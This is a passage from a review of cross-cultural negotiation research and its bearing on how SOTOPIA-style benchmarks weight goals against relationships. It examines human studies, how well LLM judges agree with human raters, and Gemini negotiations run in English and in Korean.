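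A party's individual gain is the value of the deal to that party, and the joint gain is the sum of the two individual gains. Researchers usually set the value of each outcome by giving each party a private table of points. For example, a job candidate and an employer might negotiate moving expenses and a start date. Moving expenses are worth up to 80 points to the candidate and 20 to the employer, and these values are reversed for the start date.

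| Agreement | Candidate | Employer | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The candidate wins both issues | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each wins the issue they care about more | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The parties have to reveal what matters most to them to find the third agreement. They can miss it because they are too polite to press for anything or too guarded to disclose anything. A low joint gain therefore does not prove that people sacrificed money for harmony, since ruthless bargaining can produce the same figure.

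### How negotiators feel afterwards

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that measures subjective value, or how a negotiator feels after the deal. They first asked 103 students, Boston residents and professional negotiators to recall one business and one personal negotiation and list everything that had mattered to them. Half the participants listed nothing about the terms of the deal. Those who did list terms rated them about as important as everything else, at 5.38 versus 5.31 out of 7 for business negotiations.

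Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted examples of these answers into groups, which became the four parts of the inventory:

- The instrumental outcome covers whether the terms seem good.
- The self covers whether the negotiator saved face and did the right thing.
- The process covers matters such as whether the other party listened.
- The relationship covers trust and whether the two are still on good terms.

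The inventory records a loss of face under the self and a loss of trust under the relationship, while REL combines the two. It also covers the process, for which SOTOPIA has no dimension. The negotiators report their own feelings, which a judge has to infer from the conversation.

Curhan and colleagues tested the inventory on 104 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who negotiated a transfer of recycling equipment in random pairs. The points students earned correlated with their feelings about the terms, but not with their feelings about themselves, the process or the relationship. Near the end of the course, the students rated past counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. Students who had reported higher subjective value gave their counterparts higher ratings, but the points they had earned did not predict the ratings.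 Since subjective value includes satisfaction with the terms, this result does not isolate the effect of the relationship.

Good feelings about a negotiation can also improve later results. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those with higher subjective value after the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. Subjective value showed no significant correlation with personality among the business students, which is evidence against the explanation that cheerful people both give higher ratings and negotiate better. A benchmark could use the two-round method to estimate how many later goal points a relationship point is worth. LIFELONG-SOTOPIA does not measure this.

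### When consideration costs both parties

Two negotiators who both care a great deal about their relationship may settle too early, building goodwill but missing agreements that would have given both of them more. Researchers call this relational accommodation. In 2008, Curhan and colleagues tested the idea with strangers who acted out an employment negotiation within a company. Pairs who read that the company was egalitarian reached less efficient agreements than pairs who read that it was hierarchical, but they had more relational capital, meaning goodwill between them. Pairs of women also reached lower joint gains than pairs of men.

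This experiment provides good evidence that social expectations can raise relationship outcomes and lower economic ones, because the researchers varied what they told the pairs about the company. But it doesn't measure how many points people would knowingly give up for a better relationship. In the example of the job candidate, a considerate pair that splits both issues gets 50 points each without knowing that each could have had 80. Because they never chose to give up those 30 points for goodwill, treating the loss as a deliberate trade would exaggerate how much they were willing to give up.

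It is also unclear what the result implies about cultures. Researchers usually describe the collectivist societies of East Asia as hierarchical and the United States as egalitarian. If the effect of a company's structure also applied to societies, Americans would be the ones who accommodate each other too much.

Closeness does not always reduce joint gains. Some researchers have found that people who are close share more information and reach better deals, while others have found the opposite. Valley et al. (1995) suggested that colleagues do better than either strangers or romantic partners. An agent trained to be considerate may therefore need to behave differently with a colleague than with a spouse, even if both care equally about preserving the relationship.

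### Japanese, American and mixed pairs

Most cross-cultural experiments compare pairs from one country with pairs from another, but Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, also included mixed pairs. They compared 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 pairs with one negotiator from each country. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either other group. They understood each other's priorities less well and took less advantage of an issue on which both parties wanted the same thing. Even when information about priorities was available, they were less able to use it to reach a better deal.

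The mixed pairs' lower gains therefore came at least partly from misunderstanding, which reweighting GOAL and REL would not fix. When researchers test a model against a copy of itself, the two copies share conversational habits, like a same-culture pair, so their scores may overstate how well the model would do with someone who signals priorities differently.

Other research also suggests that communication matters more directly to joint gains than general values do. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues studied negotiators in France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States. Of the five cultural values and norms they measured, only norms about sharing information were directly related to joint gains. How individualist or collectivist a country is, then, is a weak basis for predicting the joint gains its negotiators will achieve.

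### Dignity, face and honour

Many researchers now divide cultures into three types instead of two, following a scheme that Leung and Cohen proposed in 2011. The types differ in what gives a person worth:

- In dignity cultures, people judge their own worth by their own standards, so an insult does little damage. The United States is the usual example.
- In face cultures, a person's worth depends on whether others think they fulfil the duties of their place in a stable hierarchy. China is the usual example.
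- In honour cultures, a person has to claim worth and defend it against challenges. Researchers place much of the Middle East, North Africa, Latin America and South Asia here.

Honour cultures such as Qatar's and face cultures such as China's are both classed as collectivist, but a sharp reply that could preserve a person's standing in Qatar could damage it in China.

*Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2016) compared these three types of culture by having people negotiate a simulated new business relationship face to face with someone from their own country. The participants were undergraduates at prestigious universities in the United States, China and Qatar, according to IÉSEG's *International business negotiation*, an interview with two of the researchers. The Chinese and Qatari students used more competitive strategies than the Americans and shared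 less information. They also created less total value and divided it less equally.

These results contradict the simple prediction that collectivist negotiators give up gains for harmony. Aslani and colleagues point out that earlier studies had already found highly competitive bargaining in East Asia, even though theories about the region, including face negotiation theory, emphasized harmony. *The Culture of Honour vs. Dignity in Negotiation* similarly reports that Iranian negotiators were more competitive than Canadian negotiators and achieved a significantly lower joint gain.

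People who negotiate competitively may still value the relationship. If each side expects the other to exploit openness, both may withhold information even though they would prefer to cooperate. Hard bargaining also may not hurt the relationship when both sides expect it. So the experiment is good evidence of how students in these countries negotiate with a new partner, but weaker evidence of how much weight they would want a score to give to REL.

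### Different routes to a good deal

For *Culture and getting to yes* (2015), Gelfand and her co-researchers recruited 38 pairs of people from the general public in the United States and 30 in Egypt to study what kind of talk leads to a good agreement in each culture. One person in each pair represented a developer planning a shopping mall, and the other a large store that wanted the right to sublet its space. The developer feared losing control over the mall, while the store wanted protection against a bad market. Each pair had an hour to reach an agreement.

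Refusing all subletting served only the developer. Better agreements met both sides' concerns, for instance by letting the store sublet up to 30% of its space if it could prove financial hardship. The researchers scored each agreement on how well it did this and counted certain kinds of words in the recordings of 35 American and 29 Egyptian pairs.

In the United States, pairs who used more words associated with logical reasoning reached better agreements, while pairs in Egypt who used more of these words reached worse ones. Egyptian pairs reached better agreements when they used more of the language of honour, which signals integrity, strength and care for one's public image. The University of Maryland lists "analyze" and "think" among the words Americans used more, and "help", "trust" and "agree" among those Egyptians used more.

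Gelfand and her co-researchers contrast the American advice to separate the person from the task with the view in honour cultures that "the person is the task". On this account, attending to the other person's honour helps an Egyptian negotiator get a good deal. GOAL and REL would then rise together, and talk about trust and respect would not always lower GOAL. A reward that scores only the final outcome could accommodate both approaches, whereas one that gives credit for each logical argument along the way would favour the American approach.

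The evidence for these two routes comes from correlations in about 30 pairs per country. The researchers did not assign anyone to speak in a particular way, so people may talk about trust because the deal is already going well. An experiment that assigned people to speak in particular ways could show whether the language itself improves agreements.

### Disputes between people from many countries

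These experiments all involve making deals, but many SOTOPIA scenarios resemble disputes, in which the parties are already connected and something has gone wrong. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) contains thousands of dispute dialogues from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes it was the right one and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other and read a different version of events.

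The participants exchanged typed messages and could walk away after eight messages. Anyone who had no partner within seven minutes was paired with GPT-4 instead. The researchers measured how strongly participants endorsed statements about dignity, face and honour, and afterwards gave them a short version of the Subjective Value Inventory.

KODIS is especially relevant to reward weights because the participants chose their own. Before the dispute, each divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, an apology, the removal of the other party's review and the removal of their own. Their individual gain was

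gain = sum over the issues of (points given to the issue × share of the issue won)

A full refund counts as 1, a partial refund as 0.5 and no refund as 0. A buyer who gives 70 points to the refund and 30 to an apology is saying that a full refund is worth about 2.3 apologies. Averaging these answers by country would come closer to a cultural exchange rate than any of the surveys do. The measure would still be imperfect, because people might want an apology to restore their own standing, not to preserve the relationship. Participants also earned a bonus based on the share of their points they won, which gave them a reason to put points on whatever they expected to get.

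Hale and colleagues focus on emotion instead of comparing these allocations between countries. About 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% of negotiations in CaSiNo, an earlier collection of deal-making dialogues. In the failed disputes, sellers typically responded to the buyer's anger with anger, and the buyer then became angrier. Hale and colleagues find the failures remarkable because walking away cost people money, but anyone who walked away still received $0.70 of a possible $3 bonus, so a person who expected to win less than 23% of their points could expect to earn more by leaving.

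The emotions in the messages, as rated by GPT-4o, explained almost half of the variation in how people felt about the process and their partner. The link between emotion and satisfaction was not fully consistent across countries. Hale and colleagues fitted a model to some of the American pairs and used it to predict satisfaction in other same-country pairs. It explained 24% of the variation among other Americans, 21% among Canadians, 19% among Britons, 14% among Mexicans and 5% among South Africans.

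They caution that GPT-4o may have misread the emotions of people from other countries, or that the same emotion may affect people differently in different places. Either would be a problem for a judge that infers REL from the tone of a conversation. But the South African figure comes from only 84 pairs, so it is less certain than the American one.

About 56% of the KODIS participants came from the United States, and none of the 13 countries that Hale and colleagues list separately is in East Asia. Researchers therefore cannot yet use the corpus to test the usual claims about face cultures. Participants' scores for dignity, face and honour were almost unrelated to one another (face correlated with the other two at only 0.17 and 0.07), so a person can endorse all three.

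### Strangers, status and the in-group

Some evidence does fit the prediction that collectivist negotiators give up more. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found in 2002 that Japanese negotiators often proposed more cooperative solutions than Americans did. Lu found in 2022 that concern for the relationship made East Asians less likely to negotiate their starting salaries. These findings may differ from the competitive bargaining of the Chinese students because of who the other party was and whether the relationship already existed.

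Jingjing Yao, who grew up in China and worked on the three-country experiment, says in the interview with IÉSEG that people may seek harmony with friends and family but behave more aggressively towards a new business partner. Wong and Hong (2005) and Liu and colleagues (2012) found that Chinese negotiators used fewer tactics that could threaten the relationship when they dealt with members of their own group.

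Status may also explain why first meetings are competitive. Yao argues that in face and honour cultures, people use the first negotiation to establish who ranks above whom, so both sides may recognise only winning as success. Americans tend to start by assuming that the parties are equals, which makes it easier to share information. In *Culture and Negotiation*, Brett (2000) links individualism and collectivism to people's goals, and attitudes towards hierarchy to how they use power. On this account, two collectivist negotiators who know they differ in rank might behave quite differently from two strangers whose rank is unsettled.

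Gelfand and her co-researchers add that status is largely fixed in face cultures but open to competition in honour cultures. Yao's explanation may therefore fit honour cultures better, since people there can gain or lose status at any meeting. In face cultures it would apply mainly until both parties know their relative status. The experiments have not tested this, which would require varying the parties' rank and familiarity within each country.

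Jimena Ramirez-Marin, the other researcher in the IÉSEG interview, cites work by Harinck, Shafa and colleagues, who found that people from honour cultures were more generous than people from dignity cultures when they did not feel threatened. This pattern resembles a threshold more than a fixed weight, since a negotiator may concede a great deal as long as the other party shows respect, but nothing after an insult.

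The American students were the most cooperative in the three-country experiment, even though it simulated a business negotiation and Sanchez-Burks and colleagues argue that Americans pay less attention to indirect hints at work. The two findings are compatible, because a person can share priorities openly to get a good deal while missing signs that the other party is offended. An agent modelled on such a negotiator could do well on GOAL and joint gain but lose points on REL with a partner who relies on hints.

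Like the surveys, the experiments support basing the weights on the parties' relationship rather than their nationality. They also suggest that it may matter whether the parties' relative status is settled. SOTOPIA already specifies whether two characters are strangers, friends or relatives, so a designer could adjust the weights accordingly.

### What students in a single session cannot show

The participants in these experiments represent a small part of the world. Gelfand and her colleagues report that about 90% of the samples behind the usual advice on win-win agreements came from the United States, Europe and other English-speaking countries, compared with 6% from Asia and 2% from Latin America, Africa and the Middle East (excluding Israel) combined. Students at prestigious universities may also differ from other people in their countries, for example because they have less experience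 of bargaining for a living. Even the Egyptian sample, which was not limited to students, was recruited through posters and flyers at the American University in Cairo.

Researchers also usually assign both the task and how many points each outcome is worth. A participant who gets 80 points for a start date has to pursue it, even if they wouldn't care about it in their own life. Participants also can't decline to negotiate, so these experiments can't measure how often people would make that choice. Lu's finding about salaries suggests that some people do, to protect the relationship.

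Most of these experiments also don't measure the consequences of a deal. Hart and Schweitzer found in 2020 that aggressive negotiating can make people less motivated to fulfil their side of an agreement, which matters when the deal is for a service such as childcare or cleaning. A parent who bargains hard to lower a babysitter's pay may record a high individual gain and then get worse care for months. Two-round experiments capture part of this, but few compare cultures.

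The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Strangers who will never meet again have less reason to protect the relationship, so a single session may understate how much people value relationships. But participants lose nothing by being generous with imaginary money, which could make them look more willing to sacrifice a goal than they are. Both effects may also vary in strength between countries. To find out, researchers would have to run the same negotiation with strangers and with existing friends or colleagues in several countries, use stakes that matter to the participants, and follow the pairs long enough to see who keeps their promises.

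## Tests of the AI judges that assign the scores

In a negotiation experiment, people can report whether they still trust the other party. In SOTOPIA, a language model has to infer this from the transcript. The model's ratings determine what counts as a damaged relationship or an achieved goal before any weights are applied, so a culture's view of good conduct can enter the score even if the weights are neutral.

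### Two readings of an indirect refusal

In an invented example, Jun wants his friend Hana to help him move house on Saturday, and Hana's private goal is to get out of it without upsetting him. When he asks, she replies that Saturday might be a little difficult and asks whether he has found a van. He says he would only need her in the morning, and she says she'll see how the week goes. Jun tells her not to worry about it, and they chat about the new flat.

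A judge who expects people to refuse in plain words will notice that Hana never did. This judge will think she only partly achieved her goal, because Jun may still hope she turns up, and that it was a little inconsiderate to leave him guessing. A judge who is used to hints will find that Hana refused in her first sentence, that Jun understood, and that she spared him the embarrassment of hearing "no". If another agent in Hana's role tells Jun at once that she can't help, the first judge will see nothing wrong with that, while the second will find it cold.

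| Hana's refusal | Judge who expects plain words | Judge who is used to hints |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | GOAL 4, REL -1 | GOAL 9, REL 2 |
| Direct | GOAL 9, REL 0 | GOAL 9, REL -2 |

If GOAL has weight g and REL has weight r, the first judge scores the direct refusal higher by 5g + r, and the second scores the indirect refusal higher by 4r. Both differences are positive for any positive weights, so reweighting cannot reverse either judge's ranking. With the first judge, a designer who raised the weight on REL to accommodate people like Hana would only put her further behind.

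SOTOPIA doesn't specify which reading is right. It instructs the judge to check, under believability, whether an agent is "overly polite considering the context", so the first judge might deduct points there too. The human raters who helped to validate the judge saw both characters' private goals, though neither character could see both. A rater who knows that Hana wants to get out of helping will recognise her hint more easily than Jun does, and may record a success while Jun still expects her on Saturday.

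### The 2023 comparison with human raters

Zhou and colleagues tested the original judge, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, on about 200 episodes. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, rated each episode on all seven dimensions without knowing whether a person or a model was playing a character. GPT-4 followed the same instructions.

Zhou and colleagues grouped the eleven possible scores into five bands and measured agreement between the raters with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than random choice would produce and 1 if they always agree. With five bands, random choice produces a match a fifth of the time, so

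share of matching ratings = 0.2 + 0.8 × kappa

The table gives kappa, the share of matches it implies, and the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score.

| Dimension | Kappa between people | Matching bands | GPT-4 and people, model-played roles | GPT-4 and people, human-played roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 0.382 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| REL | 0.161 | 33% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
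| BEL | 0.200 | 36% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| KNO | 0.368 | 49% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| FIN | 0.714 | 77% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| SOC | 0.746 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| SEC | 0.950 | 96% | 0.22 | not given |

The main text of the paper reports an overall kappa of 0.503 and calls the agreement moderate. That figure is the unweighted average of seven kappas that vary widely. FIN, SOC and SEC average 0.80, probably because most characters score at or near 0 on them and raters can agree without much thought. The other four average 0.28, and REL is the lowest. Two people who read the same conversation put the change in the relationship in the same band only about a third of the time. Using three broader bands raises kappa for REL only to 0.211.

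Zhou and colleagues also report a "pairwise agreement rate", which is very high for REL, at 0.949. The two statistics evidently measure different things, since SEC has the highest kappa and the second-lowest pairwise rate. The raters may have agreed on the direction of the change in a relationship and differed over its size, so kappa alone does not show that they saw entirely different relationships. But a weighted sum depends on size as well as direction.

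The low agreement also makes GPT-4's correlation of 0.56 on REL look better, because no judge can closely match an average of two unreliable ratings. A third human might not have done much better. The correlation is still too weak for scoring individual conversations, because GPT-4's scores account for only about 31% of the variation in the human ones (0.56 squared), compared with 50% for GOAL. When people played the characters, GPT-4's scores accounted for 24% of the variation on REL and 61% on GOAL. Zhou and colleagues recommend GPT-4 as a judge of human players only on GOAL.

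### How the choice of judge changes the results

Human raters and the GPT-4 judge both ranked GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 above Llama-2, but the dimensions behind that ranking differed somewhat. The table shows how far GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 and how much each dimension contributed to its lead in the summed score.

| Dimension | Lead, GPT-4 as judge | Share of total lead | Lead, human raters | Share of total lead |
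|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 1.17 | 44% | 2.11 | 48% |
| REL | 0.71 | 27% | 0.54 | 12% |
| BEL | 0.13 | 5% | 0.83 | 19% |
| All seven | 2.64 | 100% | 4.43 | 100% |

REL counted for less than half as much when people did the scoring as when the AI judge did, although the nominal weights were the same. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because people rated only some of the episodes. Still, changing the judge can evidently alter the effective weights as much as deliberately changing the nominal ones.

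Using human raters instead of the AI judge can also remove the trade-off between goals and relationships. By the AI judge's scores, a large enough weight on relationships would have put GPT-4 first on the 20 hard tasks in which people faced it. Human raters put people ahead on both GOAL (6.53 to 5.25) and REL (0.78 to 0.65), so no positive weights on those two dimensions would favour GPT-4. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on differences in REL that are too small to show who was more considerate.

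On social rules, GPT-4 was far more lenient than people. It deducted between 0.07 and 0.11 points on average from the three models that people also rated, while people deducted between 0.36 and 0.67. This leniency partly explains the small effective weight of SOC in the published results. The instructions may contribute to it, because they mention only "moral rules or laws", while the paper's definition of SOC also includes norms and rituals. A judge who follows the instructions literally has no reason to deduct points when an agent greets an elder too casually.

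### Who the raters were and what they learned

Zhou and colleagues chose their raters through a paid qualification task, which 43 of 235 workers passed. Workers failed if their scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own ratings, and two members of the team at Carnegie Mellon University read the workers' written reasons. During the study, the researchers inspected the ratings with the lowest agreement and had other workers redo them if the reasons did not follow the guidelines. Zhou and colleagues do not say where the raters lived, what their first language was or which cultures they knew well.

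These are sensible ways to exclude careless workers, but they can also exclude careful workers who read relationships differently. If a worker thought Hana's hint was the kinder refusal and the researchers did not, that would have counted against the worker. The correlations therefore measure how closely GPT-4 matched people who had already shown they agreed with the research team. They can't show whether it would match people in Seoul or Cairo.

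The raters also learned from worked examples, some of which take a position on matters where cultures may differ:

- In an approved example for REL, a character named Eli reveals a secret affair, and the rater records an improvement because he affirmed honesty in the relationship. Many people would expect the opposite result.
- In an approved example for SOC, a character loses a few points because he kept negotiating after the other had offered him pizza and dessert, when he should have given in out of respect. Someone who enjoys haggling with friends might deduct nothing.
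- A rater who gives 5 on REL because two characters reached an agreement has made a mistake, according to the guidelines. The right score is 0 or 1, since 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends.

Later researchers don't always use the scale the same way. The instructions that Yu and colleagues gave their raters for Sotopia-RL include a full example in which Donovan persuades his friend Noah to watch a comedy and offers to buy him a boba tea. Donovan gets 3 on REL because the two settled their difference respectfully. Under the earlier guideline, a friendly agreement like this would probably earn 0 or 1. That gap of two or three points comes from the choice of example alone, and it is larger than most of the differences between agents in published tables.

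Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 more detailed instructions that described each part of the scale, explaining for instance that scores from -5 to -3 mean increasing conflict, misunderstanding or detachment. GPT-4's correlation with people on REL rose only from 0.56 to 0.57, and it fell on several other dimensions. The descriptions distinguished degrees of damage but did not specify what behavior causes it, which is what Hana's two judges disagree about.

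### What people saw in the Sotopia-RL agents

The 2023 correlations apply to one version of one model, and later benchmarks use other judges. For Sotopia-RL, which trains an agent on weighted rewards for individual utterances, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its scores with human ratings. Four internal annotators first rated five sample conversations and agreed on scores through discussion. They then rated 28 conversations per training method, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios, without knowing which method had produced which agent. Two annotators rated each conversation, on GOAL only. Yu and colleagues report the annotators' genders but not their nationalities.

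| Agent | GOAL, by GPT-4o | GOAL, by people | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method (imitation, then practice on its own conversations) | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Trained on the GOAL reward alone | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Trained on GOAL, KNO and REL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

People gave every agent lower scores than GPT-4o did. A constant gap would not affect comparisons between agents, and the gap was almost the same for the first two. Training on the GOAL reward raised the score by 0.37 in GPT-4o's ratings and by 0.39 in people's. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised it by another 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings, but by only 0.09 in people's.

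The human check therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning improved goal completion, but gives little support to the claim that relationship rewards improved it further. If the extra goal points appear mainly in the judge's scores, raising the weight on REL may have a drawback that the published results don't show.

The correlation was highest for the agent whose score GPT-4o inflated most. This can happen because adding a constant to all of one agent's scores doesn't change the correlation within that agent's conversations. A judge can therefore rank an agent's conversations in nearly the right order and still score that agent too high relative to others. Researchers who use a judge to compare agents should check the differences between agents' average scores as well as the correlations.

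As another defence, Yu and colleagues had five language models score the agents. All five scored the agent trained on the combined reward higher, by between 0.56 points (Qwen2.5-72B) and 0.90 points (GPT-4). GPT-4o's gain of 0.60 was the second smallest, so the gain can't be due only to GPT-4o favouring agents trained on its own ratings. But the five models' scores aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same kind of text. They may all favour long, warm replies, and the combined-reward agent wrote the longest utterances. The gain was at least six times as large in each model's scores as in people's scores.

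The human sample is too small to be conclusive. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations has a standard error of about 0.5, so a true gain of 0.60 could easily appear as 0.09. The GPT-4o averages are also identical to those in the main results, which cover ten pairs of characters per scenario instead of two, so the GPT-4o and human columns probably describe different sets of conversations. A larger check, with humans and GPT-4o scoring the same transcripts, would cost little compared with training.

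The annotators did not rate REL, so the check does not show whether people would see the improvement in relationships. The REL scores GPT-4o assigned rose by 0.92, much more than the GOAL scores, but the 2023 raters agreed least on REL.

Yu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's and the four annotators' ratings of how much credit each utterance deserved in 20 episodes. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.82 on average, and with GPT-4o's at 0.71. GPT-4o's ratings were thus fairly close to the annotators', though four colleagues are a narrow standard for judging how a remark comes across.

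### Judges prompted in Chinese and English

A language model might judge conversations by different standards in different languages. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of psychological tests in Chinese and English, and its answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. Lu concludes that generative AI is "not culturally neutral", according to MIT Sloan (2025). SOTOPIA's instructions to the judge are in English, the language in which GPT's answers were more independent.

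Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models, used only 4 to 12 questions in each task, and did not publish the questions. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new questions for each experiment and tested eight models on them in both languages. Across all eight models, language made no significant difference in any of the four main experiments.

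Individual models did sometimes respond differently in the two languages. Sun and Wang list a significant effect of language in seven of 32 combinations of model and experiment, where chance alone would produce one or two. In one experiment, they asked the models how relationships between people would develop, which is close to what a judge does when it scores REL. Language made a significant difference there for GPT and Kimi but not for the other six models. In another, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which may have hidden an effect of language. Their results are good evidence against a general rule that Chinese prompts make models collectivist, but they don't show that a particular judge scores the same way in both languages.

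*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) also reports small and mixed differences. Chinese prompts raised the models' scores for collective attribution from 2.93 to 3.05 and lowered those for individual attribution from 4.74 to 4.68. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but they are only about a third and a quarter of a standard deviation, respectively. When the models described scenes, English prompts produced more detail than Chinese ones, the reverse of the pattern in people. A designer therefore can't assume that a judge will apply a user's standards if its instructions are in that user's language.

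These experiments tested how models answer questionnaires, make attributions or describe scenes, not how they score conversations between two other parties. The difference matters because a judge that gave every agent half a REL point more in Chinese would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if the increase depends on how the agent behaves, for example if the judge adds a point for hints but nothing for plain refusals. A general lean towards interdependence and this effect could each exist without the other.

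Zhou and colleagues warn that language models used as evaluators may favour native speakers. GPT-4o may also have misread the emotions of people from some countries in the KODIS disputes, but nobody from those countries rated the same dialogues for comparison.

A more direct test would use pairs of transcripts that differ only in style, such as Hana's hint and her plain refusal. People from several countries would score both versions on GOAL and REL, and so would the judge, with instructions in each language. Researchers would then compare the differences between the two versions' scores, which removes any general tendency to score high or low. They would also need enough raters per country to separate national differences from the ordinary disagreement that Zhou and colleagues found on REL. Korean raters might, on average, score the hint two REL points above the refusal, while American raters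 score it one point below. A judge that gives each transcript a single score could then match only one group, and the benchmark would need separate judges or a stated choice between the groups.

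## Language-model agents tested across languages and cultures

Even with the same judge and weights, an agent may behave differently in another language. A ranking based on English conversations would then be a poor guide to how the agent treats people who use it in Korean or Hindi.

### The same bargain in English and Korean

The clearest example is *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026), which had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 American classified listings, including cars, phones and housing. Buyer and seller each had a private target price. Every scenario ran in English and in Korean, both with a seller who needed cash quickly and with one who did not. Cooperative buyers were instructed to concede readily, and headstrong buyers to hold to their target and concede slowly, while neutral buyers got neither instruction. Three runs of each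 combination made 432 attempted negotiations, of which 430 gave usable results.

The agents reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 16 to 35 percentage points. The table scales prices so that 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's. If the buyer of a chair wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90, a price of 0.5 is $85. The prices come only from negotiations that ended in a deal.

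| Buyer | Seller needs cash | Agreement, English | Agreement, Korean | Price, English | Price, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No | 100% | 97.2% | 0.939 | 0.704 |
| Cooperative | Yes | 97.2% | 100% | 0.751 | 0.428 |
| Neutral | No | 11.1% | 50.0% | 0.270 | 0.251 |
| Neutral | Yes | 38.9% | 97.2% | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Headstrong | No | 13.9% | 27.8% | 0.705 | 0.122 |
| Headstrong | Yes | 54.2% | 91.7% | 0.320 | 0.034 |
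| Average | | 52.5% | 77.3% | 0.513 | 0.263 |

The extra agreements came mostly from sellers' concessions. Buyers opened with nearly the same offers in both languages, but Korean-language sellers then conceded more than English-language sellers, by about a third of the distance between the two targets. Korean-language buyers conceded slightly less than English-language buyers.

Eom and Khandwekar warn that average prices are hard to compare between the two languages, because different negotiations ended in deals in each. The English average for neutral buyers and unhurried sellers comes from only four deals. Almost all cooperative buyers reached a deal in both languages, and their average price was still lower in Korean, by 0.24 when the seller was unhurried and by 0.32 when the seller needed cash. The fall in price is therefore not just a result of which negotiations succeeded.

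Part of the gap in agreement may come from how strictly the model interpreted its goal. When English-language talks between neutral buyers and unhurried sellers broke down, the buyer had usually treated the target price as a hard limit and walked away. In English, headstrong buyers reached agreement slightly more often than neutral ones, perhaps because their instructions told them to concede if they might otherwise lose the deal. A buyer who treats a target of $80 as a hard limit does not necessarily care less about the seller than one who is willing to pay more.

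A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled each turn for politeness. Sellers softened 11.7% of their rejections and other face-threatening remarks in Korean, compared with 3.6% in English. The paper's abstract attributes the gap in agreement to this difference, but the discussion says such labels cannot establish a cause. People checked the labels only informally, and softening was uncommon even in Korean.

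The difference was smaller when Qwen3.7 Flash played both roles. Agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, though the confidence interval for the increase reaches down to zero. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, but the increase in agreement was similar for all three kinds of buyer, whereas with Gemini it came entirely from neutral and headstrong buyers. Eom and Khandwekar therefore treat the second test as support only for the direction of the effect.

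They also warn against using the results to stereotype human negotiators. The Korean listings were translations that kept American locations and dollar prices. The instructions were in the same language as the conversation, and the Korean word for "headstrong" may be stronger or weaker than the English one. Both agents always used the same language, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a Korean-language seller from that of a Korean-language buyer.

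### Whether the seller did better in Korean

Eom and Khandwekar do not calculate what a seller could expect from a negotiation overall, but their figures make the calculation possible. Counting a failed negotiation as zero,

seller's return = average over the six conditions of (agreement rate × average price)

This gives about 0.33 in English and 0.22 in Korean, so the seller did worse in Korean despite closing far more deals. Multiplying the two overall averages instead would give 0.27 and 0.20, which are too low because the cooperative buyers agreed most often and also paid the most.

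Sellers got more in English than in Korean when buyers were cooperative (0.83 versus 0.56) or headstrong (0.14 versus 0.03). With neutral buyers, they got less in English (0.03 versus 0.08) because English-language talks failed so often.

Counting failure as zero treats it as no worse than selling at the buyer's target. A seller may instead value an agreement for its own sake, or badly need the sale. If each agreement earns a bonus on top of the price, the two languages tie when the bonus is about 0.45:

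0.33 + 0.45 × 0.525 ≈ 0.22 + 0.45 × 0.773 ≈ 0.57

For the chair, 0.45 is $4.50. Sellers therefore did better in Korean if they would rather accept $75.50 than keep the chair, and better in English otherwise. The threshold is almost the same whether or not the seller needed cash, but sellers who needed cash are more likely to be above it.

The buyer's return rises from 0.19 in English to 0.55 in Korean. In a negotiation over price alone, one party's gain within the range is the other's loss, so the two returns add up to the agreement rate. The English-language seller would rank higher if scored on its own gain, but the Korean-language seller would rank higher if scored on the pair's combined return. Neither score measures the relationship, because nobody assessed how the parties would have felt about each other afterwards.

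### Games in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

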